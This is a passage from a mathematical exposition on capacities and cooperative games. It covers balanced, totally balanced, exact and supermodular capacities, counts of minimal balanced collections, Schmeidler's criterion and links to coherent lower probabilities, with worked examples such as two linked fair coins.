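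Partitions make up a smaller share of the conditions as the number of states grows. Of the 41 non-trivial minimal collections that Kroupa and Studený list for four states, 14 are partitions and the other 27 contain overlapping events. These 27 include the four triples, with weight 1/3 each, and less symmetric families such as {1}, {2, 4}, {3, 4} and {1, 2, 3}, with weight 1/2 each. A capacity can therefore satisfy every condition that involves only disjoint events and still have contradictory bounds.

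### Totally balanced capacities and markets

Balancedness only constrains coalitions relative to the whole of Ω, so a balanced capacity can still be inconsistent on smaller events. In S(0.3, 0.4), each state has weight 0.3 but any two states together have only 0.4. The core contains (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so it is not empty. But if players 1 and 2 had only their joint 0.4 to divide, they could not both receive the 0.3 that each can secure alone.

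A capacity ν is totally balanced if its restriction to every non-empty event E has a non-empty core. This core is the set of additive functions on E that have total ν(E) and give every event inside E at least its capacity. S(a, b) is totally balanced exactly when 2a ≤ b and b ≤ 2/3. The first condition comes from the pairs and the second from Ω, and together they imply the others. S(0, 0.6) is therefore totally balanced, but S(0.3, 0.4) is not, because 2a = 0.6 is greater than b = 0.4.

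Kroupa and Studený cite a result of Ehud Kalai and Eitan Zemel that totally balanced games are exactly the minima of finitely many additive functions. The proof is short for capacities. If ν is such a minimum, then for each event E one of the additive functions takes the value ν(E) at E, and its restriction to E lies in the core of ν restricted to E. Conversely, if ν is totally balanced, then for each event E we can extend a member of the core of ν restricted to E by giving every state outside E the value 1. The extended function is at least ν everywhere and takes the value ν(E) at E, so ν is the minimum of these functions.

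S(0, 0.6), for instance, is the minimum of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (0.6, 0.6, 0), (0.6, 0, 0.6) and (0, 0.6, 0.6). The last three each sum to 1.2, so they are not probability measures and do not belong to the core. A capacity is exact if all the additive functions in such a minimum can be chosen from the core. Every exact capacity is therefore totally balanced, but S(0, 0.6) shows that the converse fails.

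Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proved in 1969 that the totally balanced games are exactly the market games. In a market game, each player starts with a bundle of goods and can turn goods into output, or money, according to a continuous concave function. A coalition pools its goods and divides them among its members to maximise their total output, and that maximum is the coalition's worth.

One half of their theorem follows from concavity. In any balanced collection, each coalition A has a best way of sharing out its goods, which produces ν(A). Every player can instead be given the average, weighted by λ(A), of the bundles they would get in their coalitions. The weights of each player's coalitions sum to 1, so these averaged bundles use up exactly the goods that the players own. By concavity, each player then produces at least the weighted average of what they would produce in those coalitions.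 Together, the players can therefore produce at least Σ λ(A) ν(A), and the same argument works inside every smaller coalition.

The urn's capacity is a market game in which Black owns a left glove, Yellow owns a right glove, a matched pair is worth 2/3, and Red owns something worth 1/3 on its own. No market of this kind can produce S(0, 5/6), whatever its goods and production functions.

A list of inequalities for total balancedness would naturally include every minimal balanced collection on every event with at least two states. Some of these are now redundant, because the smaller events have inequalities of their own. For three states,

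ν({1}) + ν({2}) ≤ ν({1, 2}) and ν({1, 2}) + ν({3}) ≤ 1

together imply the inequality for {1}, {2}, {3}. Kroupa and Studený call a minimal collection on an event M reducible if it breaks up in this way. More exactly, there must be an event A strictly inside M that some of the collection's events balance by themselves, and it must still be possible to balance M after A has replaced one of the collection's events contained in A. The collection {1}, {2, 4}, {3, 4}, {1, 2, 3} is reducible, because {1} and {2, 4} form a partition of {1, 2, 4}, and {1, 2, 4}, {3, 4} and {1, 2, 3} are balanced at weight 1/2 each.

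Their main theorem is that the inequalities indispensable for total balancedness are exactly those of the non-trivial irreducible collections, taken over all events with at least two states. With three states there are 7 such inequalities, one for each pair and four for Ω. These amount to superadditivity plus the inequality for the three overlapping pairs. With four states, their lists give 6 for the pairs, 16 for the triples and 18 for Ω, a total of 40 inequalities instead of 67.

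### Two ways to test for a core

The practical way to test whether a given capacity has a non-empty core is to solve the first linear programme in the proof. With n states, it has n unknowns and 2ⁿ − 1 constraints, one for each non-empty event. If the minimum is 1, the solution is a member of the core. If it is larger, the solution of the dual gives a balanced collection whose inequality fails, which can be checked by hand. With 20 states there are more than a million constraints, but specifying the capacity already takes about as many numbers.

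The alternative is to generate all the minimal balanced collections and check their inequalities. The list depends only on the number of states, so the same list works for every capacity on that many states. It can also give conditions in symbols, like those for S(a, b), whereas a linear programme would need specific numbers. Laplace Mermoud and colleagues also use the collections to study other questions about games, such as whether a non-empty core is stable in the sense of von Neumann and Morgenstern. A core is stable if, for every acceptable division outside it, some coalition could do better by moving to a division inside it.

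The drawback is the length of the list. These are the totals that Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues (2026), in *On the closest balanced game*, report, including the trivial collection {Ω}, beside the numbers of events and partitions:

| States | Non-empty events | Partitions | Minimal balanced collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 42 |
| 5 | 31 | 52 | 1,292 |
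| 6 | 63 | 203 | 200,214 |
| 7 | 127 | 877 | 132,422,036 |

The game theorist Bezalel Peleg published a method for generating the list in 1965, but according to Laplace Mermoud and colleagues nobody seems to have used it beyond four states before they turned it into a computer program. (Their 2022 paper gives 201,076 collections for six states, a figure that later work corrects to 200,214.) The method adds one state at a time. Starting from a minimal collection on the old states, it selects some of the events to receive the new state, and then there are four cases:

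1. If the weights of the selected events sum to 1, the new collection is already balanced.
2. If they sum to less than 1, the new state can form an event by itself, with the missing weight.
3. Alternatively, an unselected event whose weight exceeds the missing amount can split into two copies. The copy with the new state takes the missing weight, and the copy without it keeps the rest.
4. Two different minimal collections can also be merged, provided that their combined events have essentially one degree of freedom in their weights. The method mixes the two sets of weights so that the selected events sum to 1.

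On two states, the minimal collections are {1, 2} by itself and the partition {1}, {2}. Adding state 3 by the first case gives Ω and the partitions {1, 3}, {2} and {1}, {2, 3}. The second case gives {1, 2}, {3} and {1}, {2}, {3}. Merging the two old collections in equal parts gives {1}, {2} and {1, 2} weight 1/2 each. Adding state 3 to {1} and {2} then produces the three pairs {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2}, still with weight 1/2 each, which completes the list of six. The third case matters only when there are more states.

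Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter carried the computation as far as seven states. Laplace Mermoud and Popoli describe the method as inefficient beyond that point and look for a replacement in the theory of hypergraphs. A better algorithm would still have to write out a very long list. Bludov and Zuev (2025), in *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections*, prove that the number of minimal collections on n states grows like

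2^(n² − n + 1) / n!,

a formula that Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues found independently.

The formula comes from counting n × n tables of zeros and ones. Each column represents an event and each row a state, with a 1 wherever the event contains the state. For large n, almost all of the 2^(n²) possible tables determine a unique set of event weights, all nonzero but possibly negative, such that the weights of the events containing each state sum to 1. Replacing events by their complements changes the signs of the weights. Of the 2ⁿ ways to choose which events to complement, exactly two make all the weights positive. So about 2/2ⁿ of the tables represent minimal balanced collections, and dividing by n! removes the order of the columns. Collections with fewer than n events are too rare to affect the limit.

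Convergence is slow, and at seven states the formula is still about 13 times too large. Bludov and Zuev also prove bounds that hold for every n, which put the number for eight states between about 3.6 billion and 7.1 trillion. The linear programme for eight states has 255 constraints.

### The geometry of balanced games

The gap between the two tests can also be described geometrically. Each game on n players, with negative or non-monotone values and any total allowed, is a point in a space of 2ⁿ − 1 dimensions. The balanced games form a cone, since multiplying a balanced game by a positive number leaves it balanced. Garcia-Segador and colleagues describe this cone completely. Its facets, the flat outer faces of highest dimension, correspond one to one to the non-trivial minimal balanced collections. The cone contains whole straight lines, because adding any additive function to a game only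 shifts its core.

For n players, 2ⁿ + 2n − 2 directions generate the cone, far fewer than it has facets. With seven players, there are 140 directions and more than 132 million facets. Any game with a nonempty core is an additive function from the core with the values of some coalitions lowered, and the generating directions essentially describe these two ingredients. Balanced games are therefore easy to construct, although the inequalities that exclude other games are hard to list. The linear programme is fast because it searches for the additive function directly.

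The facets also show when the core is a single point. If a minimal collection has n events, every game on its facet has a one-point core, because n independent equations determine the n payments. For example, S(0, 2/3) lies on the facet of the three pairs and has a one-point core. If the collection has fewer than n events, games in the interior of its facet have larger cores. The urn, for example, lies on the facet of {red}, {black, yellow}, and its core is a segment.

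Capacities are harder to work with. If we drop monotonicity and require only that values be non-negative and that Ω have value 1, the balanced games form a bounded polytope. Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and Miranda (2023) show in *The geometry of balanced games* that its corners are the games with values 0 and 1 in which all the coalitions worth 1 have a player in common. There are 19 such games for three players and 471 for four.

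The description no longer holds if we add monotonicity, which turns these games into capacities. Grabisch reports that the corners of the set of all capacities take only the values 0 and 1, but this fails once we also require balancedness. For example, S(1/3, 1/3) is a corner of the set of balanced capacities. If it were the average of two other balanced capacities, each would have to give every pair the same value as each state in it, so all six events would have the same value. The values of the single states would also have to sum to 1, so that common value would be 1/3 and both capacities would equal S(1/3, 1/3). In their 2023 slides, Garcia-Segador and colleagues call the set of balanced capacities extremely difficult to study and leave its structure open.

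Garcia-Segador and colleagues (2026) use the geometry to repair a game whose core is empty, by finding the closest balanced game with the same total. They measure distance by the sum of the squared changes. For S(0, 5/6), the closest balanced game is S(0, 2/3), which lowers the value of each pair by 1/6. In a less symmetric example, four companies can earn 100 together, while the four groups of three can earn 95, 79, 64 and 88. Weighted by 1/3 each, these four values add up to about 108.7, more than the 100 available, so the core is empty. The closest balanced game lowers the values of three of the four groups of three and keeps the fourth at 64. Its core contains a single division, about (22.3, 32.6, 29.9, 15.2).

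A direct formulation of this problem needs one constraint for every minimal balanced collection. Adding a core member x as an unknown, as in the linear programme for a single capacity, removes the need to list these collections, and cases with up to 12 players have been solved this way. The closest game is the minimum, coalition by coalition, of the original game and x, so only the n entries of x need to be found. With this simplification, cases with 20 players can be solved in a few seconds.

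In their simulations, the repaired game has a one-point core more often as the number of players grows. This may be because collections with as many events as players make up a growing share of the minimal collections. They account for 22 of the 42 minimal collections for four players and 179,312 of the 200,214 for six, and the authors prove that their share tends to 1. The corresponding result for the repaired games needs the extra assumption that the repairs do not concentrate too heavily on a few faces of the cone.

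## Exactness: when the core gives back the capacity

The capacity S(0, 0.6) gives each state 0, but every measure in its core gives each state at least 0.2. The core is a triangle with corners (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4).

In the triangle diagram, the bounds on the three pairs run along the sides of this core. The bounds on the single states lie further out, on the sides of the large triangle, and the core does not touch them. A capacity ν is exact when its core touches every bound, meaning that for each event A, some measure p in the core has p(A) = ν(A). The measure may differ from one event to another. David Schmeidler introduced the condition for games in *Cores of exact games. I* (1972), and Marinacci and Montrucchio present it as a remedy for gaps like the one in S(0, 0.6).

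### Tightening the bounds

Any balanced capacity ν becomes exact if we move its idle bounds inward until they touch the core. Let

ν₊(A) = the smallest value of p(A) over the core of ν.

This is the lower envelope of the core. For S(0, 0.6) it is S(0.2, 0.6), because the smallest probability in the core is 0.2 for a single state and still 0.6 for a pair.

ν₊ and ν have the same core. Every measure in the core of ν is at least ν₊ on every event, by the definition of ν₊, and every measure that is at least ν₊ is also at least ν. So ν₊ is exact, because its value on each event is the smallest probability of that event over its own core. It is also the smallest exact capacity above ν. If μ is exact and μ ≥ ν, then the core of μ lies inside the core of ν, and a minimum over a subset can't be lower, so μ ≥ ν₊.

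For the symmetric family there is a formula. A state's smallest probability in the core of S(a, b) is either a or what remains when the other two states have their maximum of 1 − b each, whichever is larger. A pair's smallest probability is either b or twice the minimum for a state. So if S(a, b) is balanced, its envelope is

S(max(a, 2b − 1), max(b, 2a)).

In S(0, 0.6) the bounds on single states are too low. In S(0.3, 0.4) the bounds on pairs are too low, and the envelope is S(0.3, 0.6).

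Balanced capacities therefore fall into groups whose members share the same core, and each group has only one exact member, which is also its largest. S(0, 0.6), S(0.1, 0.6) and S(0.2, 0.6) belong to one group. Replacing the first two with the third makes sense when the numbers describe evidence, but not when they describe a game, because a player in S(0, 0.6) can't secure 0.2 alone.

### Schmeidler's criterion

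To check exactness from its definition, one must first find the core. Schmeidler's criterion uses only the values of ν, and it follows from linear programming duality in much the same way as the Bondareva–Shapley theorem.

Suppose that ν is balanced and we want a lower bound on p(A) for all p in the core. Choose non-negative weights λ(B) for the events B and a number λ₀ ≥ 0. Since p(B) ≥ ν(B),

Σ λ(B) p(B) − λ₀ ≥ Σ λ(B) ν(B) − λ₀.

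The left-hand side is the expected value under p of the function Σ λ(B) 1_B − λ₀, where 1_B is the indicator function of B. If this function is at most 1_A in every state, its expected value is at most p(A). So p(A) ≥ Σ λ(B) ν(B) − λ₀ for every such choice of weights.

Finding the best bound of this kind is the dual of the linear programme that minimises p(A) over the core. Both programmes have feasible solutions, because the core is not empty and all the weights can be zero. By the duality theorem, the best bound is therefore the true minimum:

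min p(A) over the core = max { Σ λ(B) ν(B) − λ₀ : λ ≥ 0, λ₀ ≥ 0, Σ λ(B) 1_B − λ₀ ≤ 1_A }.

For state 1 in S(0, 0.6), give weight 1 to {1, 2} and to {1, 3}, and let λ₀ = 1. The two indicator functions add up to 2 in state 1 and 1 in the other states, so subtracting 1 leaves the indicator of {1}. The bound is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. No choice of weights gives a higher bound, since the core contains (0.2, 0.4, 0.4).

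A capacity is exact when no bound of this kind exceeds its own value. That is the criterion: ν is exact if and only if, for every event A and all non-negative weights,

Σ λ(B) ν(B) − λ₀ ≤ ν(A) whenever Σ λ(B) 1_B − λ₀ ≤ 1_A.

The criterion for exactness includes balancedness. For A = ∅ and λ₀ = 1, the weights of a balanced collection satisfy the condition on the right, and the inequality on the left becomes Σ λ(B) ν(B) ≤ 1.

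*Balancedness conditions for exact games* (Csóka, Herings and Kóczy, 2007) states the criterion with an equality on the right instead of an inequality. For capacities the two versions are equivalent. If the weighted sum is less than 1_A + λ₀ in some state, we can add weight on that single state until the two are equal. This never lowers the left-hand side, because ν is non-negative.

### Prices for bets

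Philosophers and statisticians reached the same condition by studying bets. Suppose ν(A) is the highest price a person will pay for a ticket that pays 1 if A happens and nothing otherwise, and that the person will buy any combination of tickets at these prices.

At the prices S(0, 5/6), one ticket on each of the three pairs costs 2.5 in total and pays 2 whatever happens, so the person loses 0.5. Every balanced collection that violates its inequality produces a sure loss in this way. A capacity therefore has a non-empty core exactly when its prices avoid sure loss.

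The prices S(0, 0.6) avoid sure losses, but they understate what the person is willing to pay for a ticket on state 1. The person will pay 1.2 for tickets on {1, 2} and {1, 3} together. These pay 2 in state 1 and 1 in the other states, the same as a certain 1 plus a ticket on state 1. So the person is in effect willing to pay 0.2 for a ticket on state 1, although its stated price is 0.

The statistician Peter Walley, in a 1991 book on imprecise probabilities, called prices coherent if they have neither fault. In symbols, there must be no event A and no weights λ(B) ≥ 0 and μ ≥ 0 for which

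Σ λ(B) [1_B − ν(B)] − μ [1_A − ν(A)]

is negative in every state. With μ = 0 this rules out sure losses. With μ = 1 it rules out a set of acceptable purchases that always does worse than buying a ticket on A at the price ν(A), by some fixed margin. If there were such purchases, the person ought to be willing to pay more for A. In the example, buying the two tickets gains 0.8 in state 1 and loses 0.2 in the others. Getting the ticket on state 1 for nothing gains 1 in state 1 and 0 in the others, which is better by 0.2 every time.

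Coherence is Schmeidler's criterion rearranged. If the criterion fails, there are weights with Σ λ(B) 1_B − 1_A ≤ λ₀ in every state, while Σ λ(B) ν(B) − ν(A) > λ₀. Subtracting the second inequality from the first shows that Walley's expression with μ = 1 is negative everywhere. Conversely, suppose the expression is negative everywhere for some μ > 0. We divide all the weights by μ and set λ₀ to the largest value that Σ λ(B) 1_B − 1_A takes in any state. If λ₀ is negative, we count −λ₀ as a positive weight on Ω. These weights violate the criterion. The case μ = 0 is covered by taking A = ∅.

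The terms of the two literatures therefore correspond, as Studený and Kratochvíl (2025) show in *Combinatorial description of facets of the cone of exact games*. The core is the "credal set" of a lower probability, a balanced game is a lower probability that avoids sure loss, and a non-negative exact game with total 1 is a coherent lower probability. The envelope ν₊ is called the natural extension in work on imprecise probabilities. Researchers in that field seem not to have studied any counterpart to totally balanced games.

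### Every set of measures gives an exact capacity

A capacity is exact if and only if it is the lower envelope of some non-empty set of probability measures.

One direction is immediate, since an exact capacity is the lower envelope of its core. For the other, let P be any non-empty set of measures and let ν(A) be the infimum of p(A) over P. Every measure in P dominates ν, so P is part of the core. The smallest probability of A over the core is then at most the infimum over P, which is ν(A). It is also at least ν(A), because every measure in the core dominates ν. So the two are equal. (With finitely many states the core is closed and bounded, which guarantees that some measure in it reaches the minimum.)

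The urn's capacity is therefore exact. The minimum of any two exact capacities is also exact, because it is the lower envelope of the union of their cores. If two experts each have coherent lower probabilities, a cautious summary that takes the lower value for each event is also coherent.

The core can contain measures that are neither in P nor mixtures of measures in P. For example, if P consists of (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), its lower envelope gives 0.25 to {1} and {3}, 0 to {2} and 0.5 to every pair. The core of this capacity is a parallelogram with the two measures at opposite corners and (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) at the others. Adding the line between the original measures would not change the lowest expected value of any payoffs, but adding the other two corners can. The payoffs (2, 1, 0) have an expected value of 1 under both original measures and only 0.75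 under (0.25, 0.25, 0.5).

### Two fair coins

On three states or fewer, exactness and supermodularity are the same condition. Schmeidler proved that supermodular games are exact for any number of players. For the converse we need the inequality

ν(A) + ν(B) ≤ ν(A∪B) + ν(A∩B)

for all events A and B, given that ν is exact. There are two cases in which a single measure from the core settles it.

- If A and B are disjoint, choose p in the core with p(A∪B) = ν(A∪B). Then ν(A) + ν(B) ≤ p(A) + p(B) = ν(A∪B).
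- If A and B together make up Ω, choose p in the core with p(A∩B) = ν(A∩B). Then ν(A) + ν(B) ≤ p(A) + p(B) = 1 + ν(A∩B).

If one event contains the other, the inequality holds trivially. There are no other cases on three states, because two events that overlap without either containing the other must be different pairs, which together cover all three states.

With four states there is room for two overlapping events that leave something out. Suppose that we toss two coins, each known to be fair, but that some mechanism may link them and we know nothing about it. Number the states 1 for two heads, 2 for heads then tails, 3 for tails then heads, and 4 for two tails. If the coins always agree, the probabilities are (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2). If they always disagree, they are (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0). The lower envelope of these two measures is as follows:

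| Event | Value of ν |
|---|---|
| any single state | 0 |
| {1, 2}, {3, 4} (result of the first coin) | 1/2 |
| {1, 3}, {2, 4} (result of the second coin) | 1/2 |
| {1, 4} (same result), {2, 3} (different results) | 0 |
| any three states | 1/2 |
| Ω | 1 |

A measure in the core must give at least 1/2 to each of {1, 2} and {3, 4}, so it gives exactly 1/2 to each. The same holds for {1, 3} and {2, 4}. If state 1 has probability t, then states 2 and 3 each have probability 1/2 − t, and state 4 has probability t. The core is therefore the set of measures (t, 1/2 − t, 1/2 − t, t) with t from 0 to 1/2, which is the segment between the two original measures.

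The capacity is exact, being a lower envelope, but it is not supermodular. For A = {1, 2} and B = {1, 3}, which stand for heads on the first coin and heads on the second, we have

ν(A) + ν(B) = 1, while ν(A∪B) + ν(A∩B) = 1/2 + 0 = 1/2.

Under every measure in the core, the probability of at least one head and the probability of two heads sum to 1. The first probability is smallest, at 1/2, when the coins always agree, and the second is smallest, at 0, when they always disagree, so no single measure minimises both. The Choquet integral of the number of heads adds these two minima and equals 1/2, although the expected number of heads is 1 under every measure in the core.

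An exact game can fail to be supermodular even when its core is not thin. Studený and Kratochvíl give an exact game on four players whose core is a solid tetrahedron. Rescaled to a total of 1, its corners are (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0). The events {1, 2} and {1, 3} again have value 1/2 each, but their union has value 3/4 and their intersection 0, so supermodularity fails.

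An exact capacity can stop being exact when it is restricted to a smaller event. In the coin example, restrict ν to {1, 2, 3}, which has a total of 1/2. The only division that gives at least 1/2 to both {1, 2} and {1, 3} is (1/2, 0, 0). It gives state 1 a value of 1/2 where ν gives 0, so the restricted capacity is balanced but not exact. Csóka and colleagues give a new proof of a 1999 result by Biswas, Parthasarathy, Potters and Voorneveld that a game is supermodular if and only if its restriction to every event is exact. If every restriction is exact, supermodularity follows from the argument for events that make up Ω, applied with A∪B in place of Ω. Conversely, every restriction of a supermodular game is supermodular, and hence exact.

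### One negative weight

Schmeidler's criterion involves infinitely many choices of weights, as balancedness did before we restricted it to minimal collections. Csóka and colleagues give a version that stays as close to balancedness as possible. For each event D, they minimise the total x(Ω) over all additive functions x that dominate ν and satisfy x(D) = ν(D). If the minimum is 1, the minimising x is a measure in the core that agrees with ν on D. If the minimum is larger, or if no x satisfies the constraints, the core contains no such measure.

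This is the linear programme from the proof of the Bondareva–Shapley theorem with one constraint changed from an inequality to an equality. In the dual programme, the weight on an equality may have either sign. So ν is exact if and only if

Σ λ(A) ν(A) ≤ 1

for all weights that sum to 1 in every state, where now one of the weights may be negative. They call this condition exact balancedness. In terms of timetables, one coalition may work for a negative amount of time, which lets its members spend more than a whole day in their other coalitions. For S(0, 0.6), put weight 1 on {1, 2} and {1, 3} and weight −1 on {1}. The weights sum to 1 in every state, but the values add up to 0.6 + 0.6 − 0 = 1.2.

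Exact balancedness includes the inequalities for total balancedness. The inequality for a collection that balances a smaller event D comes from adding Ω with weight 1 and D with weight −1. They call the remaining condition overbalancedness. It covers weights that are zero on Ω and negative or zero on one event. A game is exact if and only if it is totally balanced and overbalanced. In separate work they used this split to show that certain risk-pooling games are exact when the pooled total carries no uncertainty.

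It is tempting to hope that exactness needs only comparisons between two events at a time. Csóka and colleagues have a four-player example to the contrary, which we can rescale to a capacity. Player 1 together with one or two others has 1/2, all four players have 1, and every other coalition has 0. The capacity is totally balanced, and it satisfies the supermodular inequality for any two events that make up Ω. But adding the bounds on three pairs gives

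p({1, 2}) + p({1, 3}) + p({1, 4}) = 1 + 2p({1}) ≥ 3/2,

so every measure in the core gives player 1 at least 1/4, and the capacity gives 0. The negative weight is −2 here, on {1}.

### Which inequalities are indispensable

Lohmann, Borm and Herings (2012), in *Minimal exact balancedness*, showed that minimal collections suffice for exactness too, so the list of inequalities is finite. We can easily derive this list from the minimal balanced collections. A measure in the core gives Aᶜ its lower bound ν(Aᶜ) when it gives A its upper bound, ν̄(A) = 1 − ν(Aᶜ). So some measure in the core attains the lower bound on Aᶜ if and only if the core remains nonempty when we raise the value of A to ν̄(A). By the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, it remains nonempty if and only if every minimal balanced collection still satisfies its inequality. A capacity is therefore exact if and only if the inequality of every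 minimal balanced collection still holds when we replace the lower bound with the upper bound for any one of its events.

For the three pairs on three states, raising {2, 3} to its upper bound gives

ν({1, 2}) + ν({1, 3}) + 1 − ν({1}) ≤ 2,

which is the inequality that S(0, 0.6) violates. For the three single states, raising {3} gives ν({1}) + ν({2}) ≤ ν({1, 2}). Collections of two events yield only trivial statements. So three states have six inequalities, three of each kind, and for S(a, b) they reduce to 2b ≤ 1 + a and 2a ≤ b. Studený and Kratochvíl describe the same construction in terms of set systems, as replacing one event of a minimal balanced collection by its complement, and report that it produces every collection needed.

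The original inequalities for balancedness are now superfluous. For instance, adding ν({1, 3}) + ν({2, 3}) ≤ 1 + ν({3}) and ν({1}) + ν({3}) ≤ ν({1, 3}) gives ν({1}) + ν({2, 3}) ≤ 1. Some of the new inequalities are superfluous as well once there are four states. The construction gives 124 inequalities there, from 12 minimal collections with three events and 22 with four, but Kroupa and Studený found by computation that only 44 are indispensable. They come in six types, shown here with ν(12) for ν({1, 2}) and so on:

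| Inequality between lower bounds | Same inequality for upper bounds, with the sign reversed | Number of each |
|---|---|---|
| ν(1) + ν(2) ≤ ν(12) | ν(134) + ν(234) ≤ 1 + ν(34) | 6 |
| ν(1) + ν(23) ≤ ν(123) | ν(14) + ν(234) ≤ 1 + ν(4) | 12 |
| ν(12) + ν(13) + ν(23) ≤ 2ν(123) | ν(14) + ν(24) + ν(34) ≤ 1 + 2ν(4) | 4 |

The four-player capacity with 1/2 for player 1's coalitions violates exactly one of the 44, an inequality of the type at the bottom right.

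The left-hand column contains the indispensable inequalities for total balancedness on events smaller than Ω. The right-hand column contains the same inequalities for the conjugate ν̄, reversed and rewritten in terms of ν. Kroupa and Studený conjectured that this pattern holds for three or more states. Equivalently, they conjectured that a capacity ν is exact if two conditions hold for every event E: ν(E) can be divided among the states of E in a way that respects all the lower bounds inside E, and ν̄(E) can be divided among them in a way that respects all the upper bounds inside E. Every exact capacity meets both conditions, since a measure in the core that attains the relevant bound on E provides the division.

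In their 2022 paper on the cone of exact games, Studený and Kratochvíl refuted the conjecture that a game is exact if and only if both it and its anti-dual are totally balanced. The conjecture had been checked for up to five states, so any counterexample must have at least six.

The correct answer depends on whether an inequality breaks up into two others by way of an intermediate event. One of Studený and Kratochvíl's examples, on five states, shows how this works:

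ν(13) + ν(23) + 2ν(124) + 2ν(125) ≤ 2 + 3ν(12).

The inequality ν(13) + ν(23) + 2ν(124) + 2ν(125) ≤ 2 + 3ν(12) mixes lower and upper bounds. It holds for every exact capacity, but it is superfluous because it follows from two shorter inequalities that use the event {1, 2, 3}. The first is ν(12) + ν(13) + ν(23) ≤ 2ν(123), and the second is ν(123) + ν(124) + ν(125) ≤ 1 + 2ν(12). Doubling the second and adding the first gives the long inequality, in which {1, 2, 3} no longer appears. Studený and Kratochvíl call a collection of events indecomposable if no intermediate event breaks it up in this way. They prove that, for three or more states, the indispensable inequalities for exactness are exactly those of the indecomposable collections with one negative weight. The conjecture failed because some inequalities that mix lower and upper bounds cannot be broken up.

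A simple algorithm can test whether a collection is indecomposable, and they have put the full list for up to six states online. Its length makes an odd comparison with the lists for the neighbouring conditions:

| States | Balanced | Exact | Supermodular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 41 | 44 | 24 |
| 5 | 1,291 | 280 | 80 |
| 6 | 200,213 | 7,006 | 240 |

With five or more states, stronger conditions take fewer inequalities to state. This is possible because a cone with few faces can lie inside a cone with many.

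Describing the cone instead by the directions that generate it is simple for balanced games but seems hopeless for exact ones. It is still manageable on three states, where every exact capacity that gives 0 to single states is a weighted average of five: the one that gives 0 to all pairs, the three that give 1 to one pair and 0 to the others, and S(0, 1/2). But the number of extreme exact games grows faster than exponentially with the number of states, and Studený and Kratochvíl see no prospect of characterising them all. *Linear Core-Based Criterion for Testing Extreme Exact Games* (2017) does show how to test whether a given exact game is extreme, using simple systems of linear equations built from the corners of its core.

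### Testing a given capacity

For up to six states, one can check a capacity against the published list. In general, the practical method is to solve one linear programme per event, minimising p(A) over the core and comparing the result with ν(A). Each programme is about as large as the one for balancedness, but n states require 2ⁿ − 2 of them. A computer can easily solve the 1,022 small programmes needed for ten states, but twenty states require more than a million large ones.

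Minimising p(A) and the programme of Csóka and colleagues, which fixes the value of one event and minimises the total, both detect a failure of exactness. Minimising p(A) has the advantage that the minima are also the values of the envelope ν₊, which is exact and can replace a capacity that fails the test.

Solving a few of the programmes is often enough, because one measure can reach several bounds at once. In S(0.2, 0.6), the measure (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) reaches the bounds on {3}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and the three orderings of its probabilities together reach all six bounds. Exactness can then be verified from those three measures by addition alone. When a capacity isn't exact, the dual weights are just as easy to check. For S(0, 0.6), they correspond to the two tickets that together cost 1.2.

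## Supermodularity: when the core gives back the Choquet integral

For an exact capacity, the Choquet integral of a bet on one event equals the bet's smallest expected value over the core. The same holds for any payoff function with two values, since such a function is a constant plus a positive multiple of a bet. The equality can fail for a function with three values, as it did for the number of heads when two fair coins may be linked. It holds for every payoff function if and only if the capacity is supermodular.

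### Increasing marginal weight

Suppose that B contains A, and that C has no states in common with B. Applying the supermodular inequality to the events A∪C and B, whose union is B∪C and whose intersection is A, gives

ν(A∪C) − ν(A) ≤ ν(B∪C) − ν(B).

So C adds at least as much weight to the larger event as to the smaller one. Marinacci and Montrucchio prove that this condition is equivalent to supermodularity. In a game, it means a player's contribution to a coalition never shrinks as the coalition grows, which favours large coalitions.

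In S(a, b), a state adds a to the empty event, b − a to another single state and 1 − b to a pair. These increments must not decrease, so S(a, b) is supermodular exactly when

b ≥ 2a and 2b ≤ 1 + a.

These are also the conditions for S(a, b) to be exact, because exactness and supermodularity are equivalent on three states. S(0.2, 0.5) satisfies them, with increments of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The increments of S(0, 0.6) are 0, 0.6 and 0.4, so it fails because the last increment is smaller than the second.

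Game theorists call supermodular games convex because a convex function of one variable also has growing increments. If p is a probability measure and φ is an increasing convex function with φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1, then the capacity ν(A) = φ(p(A)) is supermodular. Adding a disjoint event C to A raises the probability by p(C) whatever A is, and φ rises more over that distance when it starts from a higher point. For instance, squaring the uniform measure on three states gives S(1/9, 4/9), with increments 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9.

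### A test by elementary inequalities

It is enough to check what happens when we add two states to one event. For any two states i and j, and any event S that contains neither, the elementary inequality is

ν(S∪{i, j}) + ν(S) ≥ ν(S∪{i}) + ν(S∪{j}).

In other words, j adds at least as much to S∪{i} as to S. If this always holds, the contribution of j never falls as we enlarge an event one state at a time. Adding the states of a set C one after another then gives the inequality for C.

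There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of states and 2ⁿ⁻² events S for each pair, so the test consists of

n(n − 1)/2 × 2ⁿ⁻²

inequalities. For three states there are 6, and for four there are 24. Grabisch credits Kuipers, Vermeulen and Voorneveld with showing that none of them is redundant for games. None is redundant for capacities either, because we can turn any game into a capacity by adding a large additive function and rescaling, which doesn't change which inequalities hold.

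With 20 states there are about 50 million inequalities, but each one only compares two sums of two numbers. Checking them all takes far less work than solving the million or so large linear programmes needed to test exactness.

The capacity of the two linked coins violates 4 of the 24 supermodularity inequalities, one for each single-state set S. With S = {1}, i = 2 and j = 3, the left side is 1/2 + 0 and the right side is 1/2 + 1/2.

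The same test can be written in terms of the mass function. The left-hand side of an elementary inequality minus the right-hand side is the total mass of the events inside S∪{i, j} that contain both i and j, so a capacity is supermodular exactly when none of these totals is negative. For S(0, 1/2), where each pair has mass 1/2 and Ω has mass −1/2, the totals are 1/2 when S is empty and 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 when S is a single state. A belief function is always supermodular because it has no negative masses.

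### The integral as a lower expectation

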